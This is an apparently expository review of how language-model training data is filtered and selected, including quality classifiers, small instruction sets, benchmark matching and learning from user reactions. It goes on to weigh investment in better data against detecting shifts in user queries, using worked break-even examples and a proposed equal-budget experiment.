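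Li and colleagues then used the filter on a larger scale and added code and mathematics data. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much computing power to train. Adding reputable sources such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers raised the scores of models trained on three weaker web datasets but lowered the score of the model trained on the filtered dataset by 1.2 points.

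Later work has changed the advice to keep the top 10% of the data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that the best share to keep grows with the size of the training run, from about 3% to about 30% when computing power increases a thousandfold. The 30% figure is a projection, since it is for a run larger than any in the study. Large models apparently gain more from variety, and a filter that works well in a small trial may be too strict for the final model.

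Ettinger and colleagues repeated the best text instead of using a cut-off. Suppose a developer has a trillion tokens and wants to train on a quarter of that number. Repeating the best 5% several times and filling the remaining space with single copies of the next-best text worked better than using the best quarter once. They found by experiment that seven copies was a sensible maximum.

They also added real user conversations from WildChat to the classifier's examples of good text. A page can now get a high quality score partly because it resembles a chat with an assistant. This may well make the model more useful, but it means the score also measures how well a page matches what users ask.

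The finished model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, was trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3 32B but scored slightly higher on a mathematics benchmark (96.2 against 95.4). It scored lower on MMLU (86.4 against 88.8) and on AlpacaEval's open-ended requests (69.1 against 75.6). The two models differ in much more than their data, so this comparison is weaker evidence for curation than the controlled experiments are.

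### How many examples does instruction tuning need?

The best-known case for a small, carefully chosen training set is *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a Llama model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 prompts and responses they had selected or written. People judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. In an experiment with a smaller model, training on filtered rather than unfiltered answers from a question-and-answer site raised scores by about half a point on a six-point scale. Adding more examples of the same kind barely helped.

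LIMA showed that a pretrained model can learn to answer in a helpful style from only 1,000 examples. That may not be enough for everything users want, since people still preferred GPT-4 in most comparisons. Developers have not settled on such small sets either. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on about 16 million examples from two collections of instructions before instruction tuning began.

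Automatic selection doesn't reliably match the careful human selection used for LIMA. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested selection methods on pools of up to 5.8 million examples. Many recent methods did worse than choosing at random, and some got worse when they had more examples to choose from. Developers should therefore compare any automatically selected set with a random one of the same size.

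### Performance on unfamiliar questions

Higher benchmark scores help a developer only if they carry over to queries unlike the benchmark. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) studied whether they do in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, using more than 350 models. They adapted most of them to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested them on 15 other sets, including exam questions and questions about product reviews and medical articles.

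Almost every model did worse on the other sets. But among models adapted in similar ways, those with higher SQuAD scores usually did better on them too, and by a predictable amount. Neither the architecture nor training methods for robustness changed this relationship much. So if better data makes a model more accurate on familiar questions, it will probably help somewhat with unfamiliar ones.

Models that saw only a few SQuAD examples in the prompt, or none, were an exception. They did better on the other sets than expected from their SQuAD scores. The best fully tuned model beat the best model given examples in the prompt by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other sets. With some GPT models, raising the number of tuning examples from 16 to 1,024 also reduced this robustness. Tuning on a narrow set can therefore improve results a lot on matching tests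 but hardly at all on other questions.

Awadalla and colleagues varied the models and how they adapted them, not the quality of the examples, so their results support the case for better data only indirectly. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested whether models that need fewer examples also cope better with a shift. Across three tasks and 14 datasets, the answer depended on the task and on how the researchers had improved the model, which makes a general rule look doubtful. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) tested more than 20 models and found that larger size alone did not make them adequately robust. All three studies are too old to show how often current models fail.

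### What 64 balanced examples can do

Pretraining and tuning data protect against different failures, according to Cohen-Wang and colleagues. If a model is tuned to distinguish cats from dogs using only daytime photographs, it learns nothing from them about photographs taken in the dark and relies on what it learned in pretraining. But if most of the cats in the tuning set are indoors and most of the dogs outdoors, the model learns to use the background as a clue, and pretraining does not prevent this.

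For a simple classifier (logistic regression), they prove that the final weights have two parts:

final weights = weights determined by the tuning data + starting weights in directions where the tuning data do not vary

Pretraining can help a model handle inputs unlike anything in its tuning data, but it cannot correct a misleading pattern in that data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found results consistent with this when they compared 55 large pretrained image models with models trained from scratch. On sketches of familiar objects, some of the pretrained models did much better than their accuracy on ordinary photographs predicted. On new photographs that closely resembled the old ones, no pretrained model beat its predicted accuracy by more than 1.8 points.

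The 64-example experiment applied this to the task of deciding whether the person in a photograph had blond hair. In the full dataset, 24% of the women were blond but only 2% of the men, so a model could use gender as a clue and fail on blond men. The researchers took 32 photographs of women and edited each one to change only the hair colour. In the resulting 64 images, nothing except hair colour predicted the right answer.

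The measure was accuracy on whichever of four groups the model did worst on: blond women, non-blond women, blond men or non-blond men. A pretrained model tuned on the 64 images had higher worst-group accuracy than one tuned on the whole dataset, and its overall accuracy was high. It also worked on men, although none appeared in the tuning images. Models trained from scratch on the edited images needed many more of them to reach similar accuracy, so the small set worked because pretraining had already supplied most of what the model needed.

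The same approach could work for text. For example, in a tuning set for customer service, polite customers might usually qualify for a refund and rude ones usually not. A developer could add a copy of each request that keeps the tone but changes the purchase date to reverse the correct decision, so that tone no longer predicts the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite language research that gives this idea some support. It suggests that when pretraining helps with misleading patterns, it does so because pretrained models learn well from a few counterexamples.

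The number 64 does not carry over to a general assistant, however, because the hair-colour task has two answers and one obvious bias, which the researchers knew about from the start. An assistant handles thousands of tasks, and its developer may not know which patterns in the tuning data are misleading. Balancing the four groups also worked less well than editing the photographs, so the benefit depended on careful construction as well as balance. The experiment supports using a small set of paired examples to correct a known bias. Comparing the tuning data with what users send is one way to look for such biases.

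### Choosing data to match a task

If quality were a property of the text alone, the best pages for one purpose would also be the best for others. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* tested this with a method called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), which deliberately selects web pages that resemble a benchmark:

1. Embed the benchmark's training questions and a sample of 10 million web pages.
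2. For each question, rank the pages by similarity. A page's score is the best rank it receives from any question.
3. Train a classifier to recognise pages in the top 10%, and use it to filter the full collection.

The researchers trained more than 500 models to compare BETR with other filters. On one collection of web pages, training on data chosen by DataComp-LM's classifier took 1.8 times as much computing power as training on BETR's data to reach the same average score on ten benchmarks, and training on unfiltered data took 4.7 times as much. This suggests that the general classifier alone reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about 2.6 (4.7 divided by 1.8), and that matching the data to the tests reduced it by a further factor of 1.8.

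The advantage did not extend to tests outside the ten. These are average scores for models with 7 billion parameters:

| How the researchers selected the pages | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| To match the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| To match the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| With DataComp-LM's classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Matching the ten benchmarks raised scores on them by 1.7 points over the general classifier but lowered scores on the others by 2.1 points. Matching the 39, a much broader target, gained almost nothing on them over the general classifier. Matching the task seems to help mainly when the task is narrow.

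The trade-off was sharper when the researchers targeted one benchmark at a time in shorter training runs. A model trained on pages chosen to resemble HellaSwag scored 61.5 on HellaSwag but only 28.7 on MMLU, where guessing scores 25. A model trained on pages chosen to resemble MMLU scored 53.0 on MMLU and 50.8 on HellaSwag.

The three selections in the table also had only 19% of their top-ranked pages in common. Selecting pages to match the 39 benchmarks gave almost the same scores as using the general classifier, yet the two selections agreed on only 32% of pages. Selecting pages that resemble respected sources, either computer code on GitHub or scientific preprints, lowered the average on the ten benchmarks from 56.0 to about 52.

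These benchmarks are mostly short questions with fixed answers, so matching training data to them may raise scores more than it improves users' experience. A developer could match the data to a sample of user queries instead, but the study did not test this.

A developer who doesn't yet know what users will ask is safer selecting training data to match a variety of tasks. When the researchers increased the number of benchmarks they used to select pages, from one up to all 39, the average score on the ten standard benchmarks did not improve between one and five but rose steadily after that.

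Similar methods exist for instruction tuning. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) estimates how each training example would change a model's weights and selects the examples whose effect is most like that of a few examples from the target task. Training on the 5% it selected often worked better than training on the whole set. In a large-scale comparison, Ivison and colleagues got the best results from a simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of training and target examples. Both methods need examples of the target task, so a developer has to know what users want before selecting data.

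Quality classifiers can have the same dependence on the task. *MiniCPM4* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that data which improve a language model are also good examples for a quality classifier, so "good data" means data that raise scores on the tests in use. Recent data can also raise scores even if no one has checked them more carefully.

The correctness of training data can be judged without reference to users' queries more easily than its coverage can. A wrong dosage or a broken table is a defect whatever users ask, but choosing which subjects, styles and levels of difficulty the data should cover requires some idea of the queries.

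### Training on users' reactions

If fit were enough, conversations with a product's own users would be ideal training data. They contain the right requests in the right words, and users often say whether they liked the answer. Liu and colleagues, who studied such reactions in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, tried several ways of learning from them. The table gives WildBench scores for two small models after training on WildChat conversations:

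| Training | Vicuna 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Encourage answers that users praised and discourage those they complained about | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Imitate GPT-4o-mini's new answers to requests that had led to complaints | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Imitate GPT-4o-mini's new answers to random requests | 28.7 | 56.2 |

WildBench's questions also come from WildChat, so the requests in all three training sets came from the same population as the test questions. The sets differed mainly in what the model learned from. Training on users' reactions lowered Vicuna's score and helped Mistral much less than training on a stronger model's answers did. Concentrating on requests that had gone wrong was no better than taking random ones, and was clearly worse for Mistral.

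The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because learning from reactions requires a different training method from imitating answers, and GPT-4o-mini's answers contain knowledge that the users' comments do not. But the results are strong evidence that requests from the right users do not make up for a poor training signal.

User reactions are a poor signal partly because users sometimes praise bad answers. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. In examples they read, users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. A model that learns from this praise may become less safe.

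A complaint indicates that something went wrong, but often not what a good answer would be. When users complained in LMSYS-Chat-1M, an automatic judge that saw both the request and the complaint scored the original model's second attempt higher than its first in only 58% of cases.

Using a model to find users' reactions adds more errors. On fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. A developer can reduce these errors by having people check a sample. The developer can also use the complaints to find requests that need expert answers, instead of training on the complaints directly.

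A company can measure the effects of fit and answer quality separately with four tuning sets of equal size. Two contain requests from its own users, and two contain requests from a public log. In each pair, one set keeps the original answers and the other has answers corrected by experts. The company tunes a copy of the same base model on each set and tests all four models on new requests from its users. Comparing models tuned on requests from the same source shows the effect of expert correction, and comparing models tuned on the same kind of answers shows the effect of fit. The combined effect may differ from the sum of the two, because correction could help more on requests from the company's own users.

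## Choosing between better training data and shift detection

A developer with money for one more project may have to choose between improving the training data and watching for changes in what users ask. The case for putting training data first has four premises:

1. Broad, clean training data make a model good at most queries, including ones nobody foresaw.
2. Shift detectors raise many alarms when performance has not fallen.
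3. An alarm improves nothing until someone acts on it.
4. The right action is usually to get better training data.

If all four hold, detection is mostly a slower and more expensive route to the same data work. Nobody appears to have defended all four together in print. Many engineers who run machine-learning systems hold the second and third, and some hold a version of the fourth. Researchers tend to state the first in order to qualify it. The question is a familiar one, and Koyejo (2024) gave a conference keynote called *Is distribution shift still an AI problem?*

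### Can broad data cover queries that nobody foresaw?

Kira (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Robustness when Finetuning Foundation Models*, presents two views of distribution shift and sums up the optimistic one as "Nothing is OOD any more", where OOD means out of distribution, or unlike the training data. On this view, a developer can avoid shift by training on so much data that hardly anything is unfamiliar. Kira concludes that shift is still a problem, especially with private data.

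His talk includes results for CLIP, an image model pretrained on a very large and varied collection of captioned pictures. They compare its accuracy before and after tuning on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs:

| Test images | Pretrained only | Tuned on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 67.7% | 83.7% |
| New photographs similar to ImageNet's | 61.4% | 73.8% |
| Sketches | 45.3% | 45.2% |
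| Artistic renditions | 56.8% | 43.1% |
| Photographs that tend to fool classifiers | 30.6% | 21.4% |

Tuning raised accuracy by 16 percentage points on ImageNet but lowered it by almost 14 on artistic renditions. The results support the first premise about breadth but not about cleanliness, since the broadly trained model handled unusual images better before it was tuned on a narrower set. The pretrained model still misclassified more than half of the sketches, so broad training did not make it accurate on every kind of image.

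The main objection to the first premise is that nobody can vet data for queries they have not seen. A reviewer can check whether an answer is correct, but not whether the collection covers what users will ask next year. In Kira's sceptical view, even a huge collection has too few examples of many kinds of input for a model to learn from them, and these may be the inputs a developer cares about. Having a language model write the missing examples doesn't solve this. The practitioners' guide from hamel.dev advises using real data when nobody can verify that synthetic examples are realistic.

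Broadly trained models still fail on unfamiliar requests. Jia, who studies language models at the University of Southern California, reports that in 2025 he and a group of oncologists tested models on patients' questions about cancer. The models failed to challenge false assumptions in the questions. In *Robust machine learning with foundation models*, Raghunathan attributes many weaknesses of large models to distribution shift, despite the models' broad pretraining. In *Shift Happens*, Ni and Goyal make a similar claim about models that handle both text and images. The last two sources are summaries of talks and give no measurements.

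Feng, Srivastava and colleagues provide some evidence for each side. They say that many safety failures come from unusual prompts or responses that developers did not foresee. But they had difficulty collecting failures that were unfamiliar to existing models, because those models had already trained on vast safety datasets. To create a fair test, they had to train their own monitoring models on a restricted dataset.

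The first premise is therefore plausible for average performance but not for every group of users. Whether it holds also depends on what is wrong with the old data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that pretraining can help image classifiers with unfamiliar inputs but does not correct a misleading pattern in the tuning data.

### Engineers' experience with alarms

The second premise has the best support. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, interviewed 18 engineers who ran machine-learning systems for products such as chatbots, advertising and self-driving cars. The engineers' most common complaint about data errors was that alarms went off when the system was working adequately. Teams commonly set an alarm on every input and output column, so at least one was likely to go off on any given day.

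An engineer who worked on recommendations said, "You typically ignore most alerts", and estimated that 90% needed no immediate action. The engineer could recall only one critical alert in years. The 90% is one person's rough estimate, and an alert that isn't urgent may still be correct. But other engineers described the same problem. An advertising team put two people on each shift because the number of alerts unnerved new members. Some teams silenced alerts, so they could miss a real drop in performance.

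At Meta, engineers received an alarm whenever the share of missing values in an input rose too sharply. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, report that the engineers got so many false alarms that they silenced them. Adjusting the thresholds by hand helped but took too much work, and the engineers eventually abandoned the method.

The researchers then built a better alarm system, which groups related inputs, compares each day's data with many earlier days, and raises an alarm when a whole group looks unusual. They counted an alarm as correct only if the model's performance dropped. In tests on two Instagram systems, the share of correct alarms averaged 2.1 times that of an earlier method. Each test covered only about a month, with roughly 5 to 18 bad days depending on the system and the definition of a failure, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

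The new system also helped engineers find the cause of a drop they had failed to explain for several days. Most of the model's more than 10,000 inputs looked unusual in some way, but many in the most unusual group concerned audio, which pointed to a bug affecting sound. Meta's experience supports the second premise for crude alarms, but it also shows that a team can improve alarms by checking them against performance.

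More recent work describes similar difficulties. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries. Respondents said that monitoring added to their workload and caused alert fatigue, and that thresholds were hard to set. But 70% had encountered problems in live systems, including declining performance. The survey recruited people through social media, direct messages and a paid panel, so its percentages may not hold for the whole industry. A literature review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), still lists alarm quality and thresholds among the difficulties.

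*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) calls telling a failure from a harmless change "inherently ambiguous". It also cites a survey in which 77% of respondents had either no monitoring tools or only ones they had built themselves. Naveed and colleagues cite another survey in which most live models had no monitoring at all. So for many teams, the alternative to noisy alarms is hearing about problems from users.

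Most of this evidence concerns columns of numbers and categories, and the interviews took place before ChatGPT was released. A bug can corrupt a column overnight, while changes in what people ask an assistant may be slower and harder to define. The complaints are a reason to expect false alarms from tests on user queries, but we can't estimate how many from them.

### Why good detectors still raise useless alarms

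Most of a shift test's alarms can be unimportant, even if the test is sensitive and rarely raises false alarms. Suppose a team tests user queries every week for a year. Two of the weeks have a shift that lowers performance, five have a real but harmless shift, and 45 have no shift. The test detects 80% of real shifts and has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Type of week | Weeks | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|
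| Harmful shift | 2 | 1.6 |
| Harmless shift | 5 | 4.0 |
| No shift | 45 | 2.25 |

The team can expect about eight alarms, and only one in five will indicate a loss. Half will come from real but harmless shifts. A stricter threshold would remove chance alarms but would be a poor way to remove alarms from harmless shifts, because in those cases the queries have changed.

It is therefore better to respond to an alarm by checking a small sample of answers than by retraining. If each check takes half a day, eight alarms a year take only four days of work. But if every alarm sets off a week of investigation, the eight weeks of work could easily outweigh the damage from the two harmful shifts.

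### From an alarm to an improvement

The third premise is true, and some engineers state it strongly. One in finance told Shankar and colleagues that monitoring statistics could help explain a drop in performance afterwards but probably couldn't prevent it. In the later version of the interview study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), two engineers complained that commercial monitoring services gave them statistics they could neither interpret nor act on.

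However, this is true of any measurement, including an evaluation score, and even a carefully vetted dataset has no effect until someone trains a model on it. The premise is a good reason to budget for the response before paying for the detector, but it does not show that the detector is useless.

A detector can be valuable because it shows a team which data to collect, which the team would otherwise have to guess. At a small company that builds language software, every failed prediction went into a queue that three people reviewed once a week, and analysts then collected more examples like the failures. A manager at a bank grouped test examples by the size of the model's error, then built a separate test set for each group where the model did badly.

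These teams were looking for failures, though, rather than changes in the inputs, so their experience supports studying what goes wrong in use more than it supports statistical tests for shift. Such tests are most useful when failures are hard to see, such as when users leave without complaining or nobody learns the right answer for weeks. The finance engineer waited at least two weeks for the outcomes needed to judge each prediction.

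### Is better data usually the right response?

Half of the 18 engineers recommended improving a model's inputs to raise performance. A manager at the bank said keeping the model fixed made experiments faster, and the gains usually came from the data anyway. This supports the fourth premise, but "better data" typically meant new features, which are extra pieces of information about each case. For an assistant, the closest equivalent may be supplying relevant documents with the question, which requires no training.

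Many engineers also weren't worried about gradual drift, because they retrained their models often. One team retrained every day. An engineer at a website-building firm couldn't think of a good example of a drift problem at their company. But these teams were using fresh data from current users, so their success is evidence for keeping training data close to what users ask. A general collection of well-vetted text may not be close to what users ask.

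Frequent retraining is also much easier for a recommendation system than for an assistant. When someone clicks on a suggested film or ignores it, that response serves as a label. A question to an assistant doesn't come with a correct answer, so someone has to write or check one. Some of the interviewed companies employed people to label new data for this reason.

Sometimes the best response to a problem doesn't involve training data. A financial company's support chatbot suggested opening times it couldn't have known. The team added a rule that blocked any suggested reply containing a time, and found such rules more effective than retraining. Other teams restored an earlier model while they looked for the cause of a problem. If users start asking about a new returns policy, the quickest fix may be to give the assistant the policy.

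The fourth premise is therefore too strong as a general rule. It fits best when a model lacks a skill that many users need, and less well when a fact has changed, a tool has broken, or a narrow rule would prevent the failure.

### When do the two investments break even?

An invented example makes the choice more concrete. A model answers 85% of familiar queries successfully but only 50% of a new kind. The new kind makes up a share s of all queries. The developer can afford one of two projects:

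- Better general data raise success on familiar queries from 85% to 88% and leave the new ones at 50%.
- Detecting the new queries and collecting data for them raises their success rate from 50% to 75% and leaves the familiar ones at 85%.

The gains in overall success, in percentage points, are:

gain from general data = 3 × (1 − s)

gain from detection and new data = 25 × s

The two are equal when s = 3/28, or about 11%.

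| Share of new queries | Success before | Gain from general data | Gain from detection and new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.25% | 2.85 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 81.5% | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 78% | 2.4 | 5.0 |

General data are slightly better when 10% of queries are new, but detecting the shift and then collecting targeted data is clearly better at 20%. If general data raise success on familiar queries by g points and targeted data raise success on new queries by d points, the two options break even when new queries make up g / (g + d) of the total.

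The share in this formula must cover only queries that a single collection effort can serve. Suppose 20% of queries are new, but they fall into ten unrelated kinds, each 2% of the total. If collecting data for one kind costs as much as the general project, it gains only 0.5 points, compared with 2.4 from general data. This is a good reason to collect broad data for a general assistant, whose users may bring many new kinds of request at once, each with a small share.

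### How costs and side effects change the answer

The example assumes that the projects cost the same, that general data don't help with new queries, and that monitoring always finds the new queries. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| Original example | 10.7% |
| General data also raise success on new queries by 10 points | 16.7% |
| Detection and collection cost twice as much as general data | 19.4% |
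| Detection and collection cost 60% as much as general data | 6.7% |
| Monitoring has a 50% chance of finding the new queries | 19.4% |
| A failure on a new query does five times as much harm | 2.3% |

The rows about cost compare gain per unit of money. This is only a rough guide, because half the spending rarely brings exactly half the gain.

False alarms raise the break-even share because staff have to investigate them. Suppose the general project takes 100 days of staff time. Setting up detection takes 20 days, investigating ten alarms at two days each takes 20, and collecting the new data takes 60, so the detection project also takes 100. With 60 alarms, investigation would take 120 days, which would double the total to 200 and raise the break-even share from 10.7% to 19.4%. If a customer tells the developer about the new queries, only the 60 days of data collection remain, and the break-even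 share falls to 6.7%.

If the team takes six months to notice the new queries and collect data, the delay also eliminates half of the first year's gain. On average, a 50% chance of missing the queries would reduce that year's gain by the same amount.

The first premise matters most in the second row, because that row depends on better general data also helping with queries nobody foresaw. If such data raised success on new queries by 22 points instead of 10, general data would be the better choice for any share below 50%. Small changes can also add up. With a 10-point benefit to new queries and detection at twice the cost, the break-even share is about 55%. Any claim that one project is better in general depends on assumptions about these numbers.

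A developer can split the budget between the two projects. Suppose half the budget is enough for two-thirds of each project's gain. At a 10% share, splitting the money gains 1.8 + 1.7 = 3.5 points, more than either project would gain with the full budget. Splitting works less well if monitoring has a high set-up cost.

### Finding out the share first

The developer can't use the formula without knowing s, which requires looking at user queries, so a small amount of detection has to come before the choice. The developer can do this without a monitoring system. If someone reads 400 random queries and finds 40 of the new kind, the estimated share is 10%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

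The true share could therefore be on either side of the break-even point, but this uncertainty matters little. Wrongly choosing detection would lose about 1 point if the share is 7%, and wrongly choosing general data would lose about 0.6 if it is 13%. The sample is most useful for ruling out large mistakes, such as ignoring new queries that make up 30% of use.

Success on the new queries is harder to estimate because there are only 40 of them. An observed success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The developer should search the logs for more queries like these and score the answers before deciding how much there is to gain.

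### How an old evaluation set can favour the wrong project

Better training data do not correct a misleading evaluation score. In the example with a 20% share of new queries, suppose the evaluation set contains only familiar ones:

| Version of the model | Evaluation score | Success in use |
|---|---|---|
| Before either project | 85% | 78% |
| After better general data | 88% | 80.4% |
| After detection and new data | 85% | 83% |

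The evaluation score overstates success in use by 7 points at first and by 7.6 points after the general-data project. More seriously, it ranks the two projects in the wrong order. The score rises 3 points with the general data and not at all with the new data, although users benefit about twice as much from the new data.

A team that relies on this evaluation set could conclude from its results that detection is a waste of money. It would need to add new queries to the evaluation before comparing the projects. Ten of the 18 interviewed engineers described similar processes for studying failures in live use and updating their test sets to catch them next time.

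### Conditions that favour each

| Condition | Favours better general data | Favours detection and targeted data |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | General model with many small new kinds of query | Specialised model with a narrow tuning set |
| Subject matter | Stable | Changing in ways that are hard to predict |
| Access to logs | Little or none | Recent queries that the team may read |
| Cost of failure | Similar for all queries | Much higher for an identifiable group |
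| Feedback | Users quickly report most failures | Failures remain hidden for weeks |

**General and specialised models.** Tuning a model on a narrow dataset can make it worse at handling unusual inputs, as happened with CLIP. A specialised product may also have few customers, so one new customer can bring a large share of new queries. But if the product's subject is narrow and stable, a team may be able to vet examples of nearly everything users ask. For a model that answers questions about a parts catalogue updated once a year, accurate data probably matters more than weekly tests.

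When a subject changes predictably, a team can refresh the data on a schedule and do without most shift alarms. The interviewed teams retrained at intervals from an hour to a few months, though none had a scientific procedure for choosing the interval. Alarms are more useful for irregular changes, such as a new law or a sudden influx of users from another profession.

A team that can't read its users' queries can't test them for shift, and public logs may come from very different people. The safer choice is then to improve the general training data and run a small study of users who agree to share their queries. Kira's concern about private data applies here, because the queries that are hardest to obtain may also be the least like public training text.

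**Rare failures.** A good average can hide a serious problem in a small group. If a hospital supplies 1% of queries and success on them falls from 85% to 50%, overall success drops by only 0.35 points. An engineer at a cloud company said that, early in the Covid pandemic, the company used fixed rules to reserve resources for hospitals instead of relying on a model that improved average results. A manager of a self-driving car team described moving from overall averages to specific situations, such as cyclists and roundabouts. A speaker in a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare says a main reason self-driving cars aren't yet in use at scale is that there is no way to guarantee robustness.

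Neither project is sufficient for very rare harms, which still require prompts chosen because they are risky.

Team size also matters. Two-thirds of the practitioners surveyed by Naveed and colleagues worked in teams of ten or fewer. A team that small may learn more from reading a few hundred queries each month than from maintaining an automatic system whose alarms nobody has time to investigate.

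### An experiment with equal budgets

No published experiment appears to compare better training data with shift detection at equal cost. The closest is Thomas and colleagues' comparison of recent and older labelled examples, which did not test label quality or include the cost of detecting a change. The loss rates from WildChat don't measure the effect of quality separately either.

A direct test could use a company's logs from the past two years. Four teams would start with the same model, the same training data and the same budget. The budget would cover staff time as well as labelling and computing. The organisers would release the logs month by month, so that no team could see future queries:

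| Team | How it spends the budget |
|---|---|
| General quality | Vets and extends a broad training set without reading the logs |
| Shift detection | Tests the logs for changes, investigates alarms and collects data in response |
| Scheduled refresh | Has experts answer a random sample of recent queries each month, without running any tests |
| More of the same | Buys extra examples from the original source without further checks |

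The scheduled team is essential because the detection team would also train on more recent data. Without the scheduled team, nobody could tell whether the benefit came from detecting changes or from using newer queries. The fourth team shows how much any extra data would have helped.

The organisers should plant some changes in the logs. They could hold back all queries from certain professions, then introduce them in separate runs at shares of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. Some months should have harmless changes and others none, so that false alarms use up part of the budget. The teams should not know when a change will occur or what it will be.

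After each quarter, every team's model would answer the same random sample of queries from the following quarter. The graders would not know which model wrote each answer. The organisers would separately report success on all queries, success on the new queries and the rate of serious failures, along with the number of alarms and the hours spent on each. They would also score the models on the original evaluation set to check whether it ranks the teams correctly.

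Such an experiment could be fairly small when the difference is large. At a 20% share, the invented example predicts success rates of 83% and 80.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the experiment would need about 3,500 graded answers per team if each team's model answers different queries, and probably fewer if all the models answer the same ones. At a 10% share, the predicted difference is only 0.2 points, and detecting it would take more than 500,000 answers per team. There is little need to do so, since a developer would lose almost nothing by choosing the wrong project.

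Each premise implies a different result. If broad, vetted data prepare a model for unforeseen queries, the general-quality team should do about as well on the planted groups as the teams that trained on them. If alarms mostly waste time, the scheduled team should beat the detection team. If detection directs data work to the right place, the detection team should have its largest lead over the scheduled team when a new group appears suddenly and is too small to make up much of a random sample. One company's logs would not be enough to generalise from, so the experiment should include at least a general assistant and a specialised product.
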